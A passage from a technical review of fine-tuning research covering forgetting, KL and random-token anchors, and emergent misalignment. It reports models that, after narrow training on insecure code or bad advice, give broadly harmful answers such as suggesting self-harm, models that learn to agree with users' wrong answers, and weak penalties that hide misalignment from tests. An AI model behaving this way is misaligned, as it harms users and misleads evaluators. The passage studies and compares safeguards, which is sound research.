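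Forgetting here means the average rise in loss on text such as English and code, so the experiments do not measure changes in refusals or other trained habits. The remedy also depends on the new data lacking much of the old vocabulary. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the English instruction set Alpaca, the larger ε on the output embeddings removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Applying it to the rest of the network removed about a third in the two models they tried, but reduced one model's new learning by 6.7%.

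A developer can check for missing vocabulary before training by counting tokens. For the Pythia models, 63% of the tokens in the old-domain test text were rare or absent in the Korean data, compared with 34% for a mathematics dataset. Within each model, ranking three new domains by this share gave the correct order of how much each caused the model to forget, but the share could not predict the amount. The check has to happen before training because editing the drifted embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten.

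## Choosing the inputs on which closeness is enforced

Every anchor compares the new model with the old one on particular inputs, which the developer has to choose. A KL penalty needs prompts, replay needs texts, and EWC needs data for its Fisher estimate. How well an anchor preserves the old model's behavior on other inputs depends on how well closeness on the chosen inputs generalizes.

Reinforcement-learning software normally computes the KL penalty on the new task's prompts, because the model is already answering them. A developer can instead use prompts from earlier tasks, but this requires keeping those prompts and knowing which abilities to protect. Broad samples, such as web text or text generated by the reference model, cover more abilities but each less thoroughly. Random token strings require no data and work better than one might expect.

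A short calculation shows what an anchor guarantees by itself. Suppose a share f of the anchor inputs are prompts from an old task. KL is never negative, so the average over all anchor inputs is at least f times the average on the old-task prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{anchor}}}{f}$$

If one anchor input in a hundred comes from the old task, an average KL of 0.01 nats over the anchor inputs still allows an average of 1 nat on that task. If no anchor inputs come from the old task, as when the KL is computed only on new-task prompts, the average places no limit on the KL there. Any protection for the old task then comes from the weights it shares with the new one.

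### The bound on old-task loss

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on how much performance on an old task can change:

$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_\theta)\big| \le B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar K_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is a model's average reward on the old task, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the checkpoint saved when training on that task ended. B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar K_{\text{old}}$ is the forward KL per token, averaged over old-task prompts and the reference model's answers to them. Multiplying it by H gives the KL for a whole answer, so this is Pinsker's inequality applied to the old task.

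For a pass/fail reward and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most ten percentage points requires a KL of about 0.00001 nats per token. This is so small that the bound is more useful for deciding where to measure KL than for setting a target. The bound may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting only loosely.

Two other papers also focus on the old task's prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound using reverse KL, with a constant twice as large. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that one small update raises the old task's loss by at most a constant times the KL between the models before and after it, measured on old prompts. This can hold only if the model is already at a minimum of the old loss. Elsewhere, a small step changes the loss in proportion to the step's size but the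 KL in proportion to the square of that size, so a small enough step can raise the loss by more than the bound allows.

### Forgetting on unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Some used datasets published years before the model, so the model had probably seen them in pretraining, and one relied on a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), from five datasets released between May and October 2025. The tasks cover medical images, shortest paths on a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the model scored poorly before being trained on them, and the correct answers were generally less probable under that model than those in an older benchmark.

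They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on the five tasks in turn. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips updates per answer instead of per token.

| Method | All tasks, each just after training | All tasks, at the end | Navigation, just after training | Navigation, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 72.8% | 5.7% |
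| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 15.3% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 85.9% | 43.2% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused a lot. With GRPO, the model ended up below the 20.8% it had scored on navigation before any training. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not quite even, because the reinforcement-learning models reasoned before answering and the supervised models answered directly.

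Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's KL term, computed on current-task prompts, reduced learning without preventing forgetting. From their results, the penalty seems unreliable, though it can help. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy just after training by less than a point and raised final accuracy by almost four points. The 2-billion-parameter model fits their conclusion better, since the penalty cut accuracy just after training from 55.9% to 48.8% and left final accuracy two points lower. In both models, average accuracy fell about 40% less between the two measurements when the penalty was on, though in the smaller model the penalty also left less accuracy to lose. They tried only one coefficient, 0.04, and report no run with the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

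### Continual Policy Optimization

The bound requires old-task prompts, which a developer may no longer have. In Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), Luo and colleagues therefore replace the old-task KL with a penalty on the weights, as EWC does, but without computing Fisher information. They assume that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task matter most for that task.

After each task, CPO ranks the weights in every weight matrix by how far they moved and adds the top few per cent to a protected set. The share was 2.5% for the two larger models and 10% for the smallest. During later tasks the loss is

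$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} |\theta_i - \theta_{\text{prev},i}|$$

where S is the protected set, |S| is the number of weights in it and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the checkpoint from the end of the previous task.

The case for using movement comes from the formula for a policy-gradient step. The gradient for each weight is a reward term times the derivative of the answer's log-probability, and the average square of that derivative is the Fisher information. Over N steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η,

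$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\theta_i)^2\big] = \eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_i\,F_i$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared reward term. $C_i$ depends on how consistently the gradient points the same way. If the size of the reward term is unrelated to that of the derivative, $C_i$ is N when the direction is random and approaches N² when it never changes. Over 600 steps, a weight with a steady gradient could therefore move as far as one with up to 600 times its Fisher information. The experiments also used a version of the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

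Movement was still a useful guide to which weights to protect. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO reached a final average accuracy of 67.3%, against 55.9% for GSPO alone, and learned the tasks about as well. Accuracy on navigation fell only from 83.6% to 73.7%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave an average of 56.2%. Replacing the absolute value in the penalty with a square gave 57.4%, probably because a squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, which can add up across many weights. CPO did equally well at 8 billion parameters but helped less at 2 billion, where final accuracy was 53.8%, against 49.9% for GSPO.

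CPO does not directly protect what the model learned in pretraining, because the protected set is empty during the first task and afterwards contains only weights that earlier tasks moved. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on 11 outside benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3% with CPO, while it fell to 50.9% with GSPO. But with CPO, the model's score on one of those benchmarks, RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

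### Damage from a single new task

In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses after training on a single task. They trained the three Qwen3-VL models separately on MRCL's medical, navigation and puzzle tasks, for 600 steps each, and tested them on ten outside benchmarks. They also proposed the worst-k curve as a way to look for these losses.

In one run, GRPO with weight decay taught the 2-billion-parameter model to navigate. The average relative change in its scores on the ten benchmarks was +0.4%, but its score on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, fell by 40.5%. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to compare, 20 had an average change better than −5% but lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark.

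The largest loss under reinforcement learning without an anchor was 67%, also on CountBenchQA, after GRPO training on medical images. Kumar and colleagues summarize this figure alongside averages that stayed flat, but all ten benchmarks fell in this run, by about 36% on average, and any ordinary report would have revealed the damage. The model still wrote fluent reasoning but described objects not in the picture, took shortcuts and stopped checking its answers. The same training with weight decay lost 31% on CountBenchQA, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the settings.

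The medical runs may also be unusually severe. Kumar and colleagues' models reached up to 100% on the medical task, whereas Luo and colleagues' models, trained for half as many steps, never exceeded 80% on held-out questions from the same dataset. A score near 100% on unseen questions would be surprising for models of this size, so Kumar and colleagues' scores may include questions from training. If so, the models had largely memorised the task, and stopping the run earlier would probably have done less harm.

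### Penalising drift on random tokens

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), computes the penalty on meaningless text. The developer generates 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, drawing each token at random from the whole vocabulary. The developer then runs the reference model on them once and stores a summary of its next-token predictions at every position. Each training step runs the new model on a few of these sequences and penalizes differences between its predictions and the stored ones.

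Anthony Robins's 1995 pseudopatterns used the same idea, pairing random inputs with a network's recorded outputs. The information about what the model has learned is in the reference model's responses, not in the inputs, and most changes to a network's weights will alter its response to almost any input.

CFA measures the difference with token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model:

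$$w_t\,\Big\|\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big)\,\frac{e_v}{\sqrt d}\Big\|^2$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token v, d is the embedding dimension and $w_t$ is the weight for position t. This measure is the squared distance between the average embeddings that the two models predict. Moving probability from "car" to "automobile" changes it little because their embeddings are similar, whereas KL does not take that similarity into account. The measure can also miss changes, because with about 152,000 tokens and embeddings of about 2,000 numbers, many different distributions have the same average embedding.

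The position weight is the variance of the token log-probability under the reference model. It is large where the model assigns most of the probability to a few plausible tokens, and close to zero where it puts nearly all the probability on one token or spreads it almost evenly across the vocabulary.

Storing average embeddings also saves memory. For the smallest model, they take about 11 GB in a 16-bit format, whereas full probability distributions would take about 800 GB. Once the embeddings are stored, the developer can unload the reference model. CFA added about 11% to the time per training step, compared with 37% for GRPO's ordinary KL penalty.

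### Comparison with other anchors

Kumar and colleagues compared CFA with several alternatives on all nine combinations of task and model size. The table shows each method's largest relative loss on any benchmark. It excludes runs that learned much less of the new task than typical reinforcement-learning runs did.

| Method | What the anchor covers | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no weight decay | Nothing | 67% |
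| GSPO | Nothing | 53% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | New-task prompts | 36% |
| GSPO with EWC | Curated images and text | 94% |
| CPO | Weights that moved earlier in the run | 65% |
| CFA's penalty on real data | Curated images and text | 20% |
| CFA | Random tokens | 9% |

The curated data came from public training sets covering five kinds of ability. The ranking of the older methods changed from run to run, so it would have been difficult to choose the best one in advance.

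The comparison is unfair to CPO, which is designed for a sequence of tasks. Kumar and colleagues adapted it by cutting each run into three segments and protecting the weights that moved most in earlier segments. Those weights matter to the new task, so there is little reason to expect protecting them to preserve older abilities. They did not test CFA on a sequence of tasks, where CPO did well.

EWC's result has two possible explanations. One is that its Fisher estimates might not have applied for most of the run. Kumar and colleagues calculated how far the weights can move before EWC's quadratic approximation loses its error guarantee, and found that training passed that distance within about 120 of the 600 steps. The other is that the 94% loss might reflect a broken answer format more than a lost ability, because it came from one document-reading test, on which the model fell from 64.4%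 to 3.8% while its score on describing charts held steady.

CFA changes both the inputs and the measure of difference, so another experiment varied them separately. The table shows the largest loss on any benchmark after training the smallest model on navigation, with accuracy on the new task in brackets.

| Penalty | Curated real inputs | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 15% (83%) | 15% (84%) |
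| KL with position weights | 15% (89%) | 6% (92%) |
| Embedding distance | 16% (85%) | 12% (88%) |
| Embedding distance with position weights | 14% (86%) | 3% (87%) |

GRPO with its usual KL penalty, applied on navigation prompts, lost 33% and reached 76%. Much of the improvement over this result seems to come from applying the penalty to inputs other than the new task's prompts, though the runs in the table also used GSPO instead of GRPO. Random tokens did at least as well as real data in every row. The advantage of embedding distance over KL is less certain, because the model trained with position-weighted KL learned more of the new task, and the gap between 3% and 6% is within the noise of the tests.

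The number of anchors matters too. With 320 sequences, the loss was 15% for random tokens and 9% for real data. With 640, 1,280 and 2,560 sequences, it was 9%, 3% and 3% for random tokens, and 25%, 14% and 13% for real data. Kumar and colleagues describe the real anchors as reaching a plateau, but the jump to 25% and the drop that followed suggest considerable variation between runs. They repeated only the 1,280-sequence setting with different random seeds. In scores averaged over three seeds, the largest loss was 3.8% for random tokens and 13.7% for real data, so the difference at that setting looks reliable.

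CFA also worked on two other vision-language models trained on the medical task. It reduced GSPO's largest loss from 43% to 5% on InternVL3.5-1B and from 48% to 4% on Gemma 4 E2B. With supervised fine-tuning, it helped less than Kumar and colleagues state. They report a largest loss of 9.1%, but in their results the CountBenchQA score fell from 82.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 19%. Without CFA, the score fell to 17.5%.

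### The transfer coefficient

Kumar and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the transfer coefficient, which measures how much an ability can change while the anchor outputs barely move. Let δ be a change in the weights, limited to the directions S in which training moves them. Let $G_{\text{ability}}$ and $G_{\text{anchor}}$ be matrices that measure how strongly such a change affects outputs on the ability's inputs and on the anchor inputs. Then

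$$\kappa = \max_{\delta \in S}\;\frac{\delta^\top G_{\text{ability}}\,\delta}{\delta^\top G_{\text{anchor}}\,\delta}$$

If training ends with an anchor penalty of ε, drift on the ability is at most κε, provided the weight changes are small.

Suppose training can move the weights in two directions. A unit step in the first changes outputs on counting questions by 4 units and anchor outputs by 1. A unit step in the second changes them by 0.1 and 0.5. The ratios are 4 and 0.2, so κ is 4, and an anchor penalty of 0.001 limits drift in counting to 0.004. If a third direction changed counting without affecting the anchor outputs, κ would be infinite and the anchor would put no limit on drift in counting.

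Real anchors tend to have a small coefficient for abilities that resemble them, but the coefficient can be infinite for other abilities. Random tokens spread their sensitivity more evenly over the directions, so they are a reasonable choice when nobody knows which ability is at risk. Kumar and colleagues prove that well-chosen content can improve on random tokens only by a limited factor, which a developer can calculate without test data.

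Results on six further benchmarks partly supported this account. On text recognition, which the curated data covered, the model trained with curated anchors lost 0.9%, compared with 7.4% for the model trained with random tokens. On understanding diagrams, which the curated data did not cover, curated anchors led to a 6.5% loss and random tokens to a slight gain. The largest difference was in locating buttons on a screen. The model trained with curated anchors began reasoning at length on 99% of these questions, though it was prompted to answer directly, and lost 30%, partly because some answers hit the length limit. The model trained with random tokens kept answering directly and improved by 6%. Across the other five benchmarks, the largest loss was similar for the two kinds of anchor.

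The theory doesn't fully account for CFA's success. Like the approximation behind EWC, the guarantee holds only for small weight changes, although CFA's penalty remains exact however far the weights move. The random sequences also contain no images, so they never pass through the vision encoder, which processes images. If training changes the encoder, the transfer coefficient for visual abilities is infinite. CFA preserved those abilities anyway, perhaps because most of the damage occurred in the language part of the model.

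### Text-only models and conflicting tasks

The case for random anchors is much weaker for text-only models because they forget less. Kumar and colleagues trained four such models, the largest dense one with 3 billion parameters, on arithmetic, medical terminology and search queries. The largest loss on any benchmark was 7.2%, and CFA reduced it to 1.7%. One model still refused 98.3% of harmful prompts after training on school mathematics without an anchor. This is reassuring about reinforcement learning, but it does not test whether random tokens would protect refusals during training that would otherwise weaken them.

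The replay experiments by Shen and colleagues also showed that a text model can lose some of what it learned on the training task even when it forgets little on outside benchmarks. They trace part of this forgetting to GRPO, in which the reward provides no training signal for a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The reward therefore stops reinforcing a prompt once the model has mastered it, and cannot restore the ability if later updates destroy it completely. A KL penalty would continue to act on those prompts.

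Kumar and colleagues do not know in advance which tasks will cause severe forgetting, but they suggest that forgetting is worse when the model starts with little competence or can memorise the answers. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a model must move further to succeed on a task it rarely gets right. However, the correlation between starting competence and retention across their nine combinations was only 0.40, which could easily arise by chance.

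Random anchors are also limited when the new task conflicts with an old ability. In one text-only test, Kumar and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, and its score on ordinary school mathematics fell from 25.5% to 13.8%. Random tokens can discourage changes that the new task doesn't require, but this task requires changing how the model interprets a plus sign. To keep both meanings, the developer has to include real examples that show when the old one applies. Using half real and half random anchors may be a sensible default for abilities close to the new task. In a small image-classification test, a model trained with such a mixture retained the old task nearly as well as with random anchors alone and learned the new one better.

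## Fine-tuning an aligned model on a narrow task

The experiments described so far mostly tested whether a model keeps its abilities, such as counting or mathematics. A developer who adapts a finished chat model also needs to preserve its good behavior. Training on a few thousand bad examples on one subject can make a model behave badly on many others.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a survey failed to predict it.

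Forgetting may be part of the cause. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning on harmless data also causes some misalignment, though much less. But training on bad examples also seems to strengthen features already in the model that correspond to a bad character. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found such features, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly.

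Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The training data may explain part of the gap. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the same Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code and 20–26% after training on bad advice.

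### A KL term in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed texts, so a KL penalty avoids the sampling and gradient problems that arise in reinforcement learning. The loss is the output-anchoring loss from the first section, with the next-token loss on the example answers as the new-task term. At each position in an answer, the penalty measures the difference between the trained model's and the reference's full next-token distributions, given the same preceding text.

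The penalty adds one forward pass per example. With LoRA, it needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the small added matrices turns the trained model back into the reference.

The anchor inputs here are the fine-tuning examples themselves, though a developer can compute the KL term on separate texts instead.

### Five safeguards compared

Kaczér and colleagues took the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models but cannot tell whether their data is harmful. A good safeguard would prevent general misalignment but still let the model learn whatever the data teaches, including narrow bad behaviour. This is a demanding test because the model has to learn to give bad medical advice while behaving well on everything else.

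The comparison covered five methods. The KL penalty used β = 0.1 on the fine-tuning examples. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models, measured at every fifth layer. Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it, and removes the direction afterwards. Inoculation prompting trains the model under the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and drops the prompt later. Interleaving mixes in ordinary requests with good answers, equal in number to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

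Each run trained on 5,400 examples for one epoch. The four datasets contained insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage on held-out questions from the training subject. An ideal safeguard would lower the first figure without changing the second.

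| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
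| Interleaving, random examples | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset, but it also removed roughly half of the narrow behaviour on average. Interleaving selected examples removed slightly more of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact. The KL penalty's clearest advantage was in coherence, where it cut the average share of incoherent answers to general questions from 18% without a safeguard to about 1%.

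Varying β on the medical data shows how closely the two effects are linked:

| β | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

None of these values removed the general misalignment while keeping all the narrow behaviour. The trade-off was milder on insecure code, where β = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the rate of narrow behaviour at 50.2%.

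The 32-billion-parameter model became more misaligned, and the ranking of the safeguards changed. After medical training without a safeguard, 35.4% of its general answers were misaligned. The KL penalty lowered this to 2.5%, and a 5% share of selected examples lowered it to 7.9%. Raising that share to 20% reduced general misalignment to 1.2%, while the rate of bad medical advice was 58.8%, compared with 64.3% without a safeguard and 37.7% with the KL penalty. The persona vector cut general misalignment to 0.4%, but it also cut bad medical advice to 3.2%, so the model learned almost nothing from the data.

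Small gaps between methods in these results mean little, because most figures come from a single run and there are only eight general questions, in three formats. Kaczér and colleagues report two figures for the same KL setting on legal data, 2.2% and 3.0%.

### Effects on harmless tasks

A company that applies a safeguard to every customer's fine-tuning will mostly apply it to harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested safeguards on a harmless task in which arithmetic operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of the task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before fine-tuning. With the other methods, the model learned about as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

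A calculation suggests why the penalty blocked learning so completely. Suppose the reference gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million, because it puts nearly all its probability on 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. If the penalty is a reverse KL, as the order of the models in the paper's formula suggests, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when the trained model gives the new token a probability of about 69%. If the reference's probability is one in a billion, the best value is 48%. An answer that needs six such tokens in a row would then be right about 10% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. A forward KL with the same coefficient would allow 91% per token and 56% for the whole answer, so it should obstruct this kind of learning less, but nobody has compared the two on this task.

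The penalty did not hurt performance on another unfamiliar task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model got no exact matches before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. This is probably because the answers are phrases copied from a passage in the prompt, and the reference model would assign these a much higher probability than a wrong sum. How much a KL penalty obstructs a task seems to depend more on how low a probability the reference model assigns to the correct answers than on how new the subject is.

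They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. Without a safeguard, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 gave 88%, and β = 1.0 gave 61%, which is lower than before training. Alternating the reinforcement-learning batches with supervised batches of safety data gave 91% to 94% at most of the proportions of safety data they tried. Steering with the persona vector prevented any improvement, and at the strength used in the main experiments it lowered accuracy to 38%. One explanation is that reinforcement learning depends on the model's own answers, and a model steered towards evil may write few good ones to reward.

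### Selecting safety examples by perplexity gap

The best method in the 7-billion-parameter comparison chose its safety examples by how badly a misaligned model predicts them. To set it up, the developer first fine-tunes a few models to be misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues always used models trained on subjects other than the one under test, to imitate a company that has never seen the customer's data. Each candidate example is a request with a good answer. The developer computes the average loss per token on that answer under the misaligned models, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$, and under the aligned one, $L_{\text{ref}}$. (Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.) The score is the relative gap:

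$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps short answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking.

Suppose the aligned model and the misaligned models all predict a recipe with a loss of 1.0 nats per token. The recipe scores about zero, and training on it does little to discourage misalignment because a misaligned model is just as likely to write it. If an answer about how to treat an old friend has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones, it scores about 0.6. A model drifting towards misalignment would have a rising loss on that answer, so training on it counteracts the drift.

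Refusals rank very high on this score, because misaligned models often comply with harmful requests. Training on many refusals made the models' answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near its start.

With refusals left in, the selected examples produced more general misalignment than random ones in the 32-billion-parameter model (13.8% against 3.2% on legal data, and 14.4% against 5.3% on security data). Removing refusals lowered these rates to 4.0% and 5.7%, about the same as with random examples. The study did not test random examples with refusals removed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the ranking.

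In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) came close to the missing run by interleaving random harmless examples without refusals, equal to 20% of the data. On medical data, general misalignment fell from 34.4% to 5.6%, a cut of about 84%. At the same share, the earlier study had cut it by 84% with unfiltered random examples and by 98% with selected ones. Ranking the examples therefore seems to help on medical data, though the two studies used different judge models.

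Selection also kept the added data from making the model less coherent. With random examples at 20%, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were incoherent 30% of the time on average, compared with 13% for selected examples. Having the original model write the answers to randomly chosen requests worked nearly as well, at 14%. Selection adds little compute, since scoring 10,000 candidates takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred fine-tuning runs take about 80.

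### KL on separate alignment examples

A KL penalty appears to work much better when it is computed on inputs from outside the narrow task. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and compared seven methods that use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to keep the model's general behavior aligned. Mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent general misalignment unless they were weighted heavily, and then the model learned less from the medical data. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave the best trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning from the medical data. It did better than more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment examples.

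The two studies used similar numbers of safety examples, since 5% of 5,400 is 270, but they ranked KL penalties and mixing in opposite orders, probably mainly because they measured the KL on different data. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the bad advice, so any change that made the advice more likely also raised the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on unrelated requests, so the model could learn the medical task without penalty as long as its answers to those requests stayed the same.

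The comparison by Kaczér and colleagues therefore changes both the loss and the data, because their interleaving runs trained on general requests and their KL runs had none. Azarbal and colleagues kept the examples fixed and changed only the loss, so their result is better evidence that a KL penalty makes better use of a small set. A plausible reason is that next-token training can lower its loss by memorising 300 answers, whereas the KL penalty starts at zero and grows only when the model's predictions on those examples change. Neither study computed a KL penalty on examples selected by perplexity gap, which might combine the strengths of both methods.

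A developer who wants the model to learn the behaviour in the new data should compute the KL on other requests. A company that distrusts its customers' data may prefer to compute the KL on that data. This requires no safety examples and weakens whatever the model would learn from the data, but it risks blocking legitimate tasks such as the altered arithmetic.

Separate examples protect only behavior similar to what they show. Azarbal and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers, including on medical advice and capital cities. The researchers then added examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities. These helped mainly on related subjects. The model stopped agreeing with wrong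 answers about greatest common divisors only when the added examples covered that subject. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern matches what the transfer coefficient predicts when anchor inputs are unlike the ability at risk.

The same effect is sharper in a toy experiment, where a model first learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, with words drawn from seven categories. The model was then fine-tuned with the colours reversed for one category, and its accuracy on all the others fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the fine-tuning data restored accuracy on that word and little else, while adding five words from one category also improved accuracy on some categories that were not in the data.

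### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn this narrow solution, but that the general solution, giving bad advice on other subjects too, has a lower training loss and withstands perturbation better.

An earlier research update by Soligo and Turner, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, describes how they produced the narrow solution. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 60% of the model's answers to medical questions were bad and 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With 12 good examples for every bad one, general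 misalignment fell to zero, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty on other subjects worked much better. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a close parallel in another subject, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. While training on the bad medical advice, they penalised KL divergence from the original chat model on both kinds of answer. The best models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Including the incorrect answers probably matters because it keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's even in text where bad advice has already begun.

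They compared the solutions by rescaling the learned weight changes and by adding noise to them. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change in the weights, and its loss rose more slowly as noise increased. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and continued training on the medical data, it became generally misaligned again. According to Kaczér and colleagues, this takes minimal training without the penalty.

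In the discussion under the update, one of the researchers suggests why the general solution fits better. A narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not before giving bad advice, and some classifications will be uncertain. If it misclassifies one question in fifty and gives the expected bad answer a probability of only 1%, its average loss rises by 0.09 nats per question. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this loss. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not tested it.

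If the general solution fits the training data better, adjusting the learning rate cannot avoid that solution without some loss of fit. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved behavior at a similar or lower training loss. The loss of fit may be small, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the new task before they become misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

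The update also warns that a weak KL penalty can hide general misalignment. With a lower coefficient, some models gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the learned weight changes. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. Scaling up the weight changes did not produce general misalignment in models trained with a higher coefficient.

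### Penalties on internal features

LDIFS had little effect in the comparison of five methods, although it was designed to prevent forgetting. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) proposed it after finding that models forget fewer concepts when they stay close to the pretrained weights, and that distance between internal features is a better measure of closeness than distance between weights. The paper left language models to future work.

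The feature-distance penalty may have failed on emergent misalignment mainly because it was too weak. Kaczér and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and none noticeably changed either general or narrow misalignment. A penalty strong enough to keep the activations close to the original model's should have reduced at least the narrow behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues also tested a penalty on internal activations, measured on their alignment examples at every layer, and it did worse than the KL penalty.

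Penalising a few chosen features has worked better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They compared an aligned Llama model of 8 billion parameters with a misaligned version and picked 20 features that passed two tests. Pushing the feature in one direction had to make the aligned model misbehave, and pushing it the other way had to repair the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalised only changes in the harmful direction:

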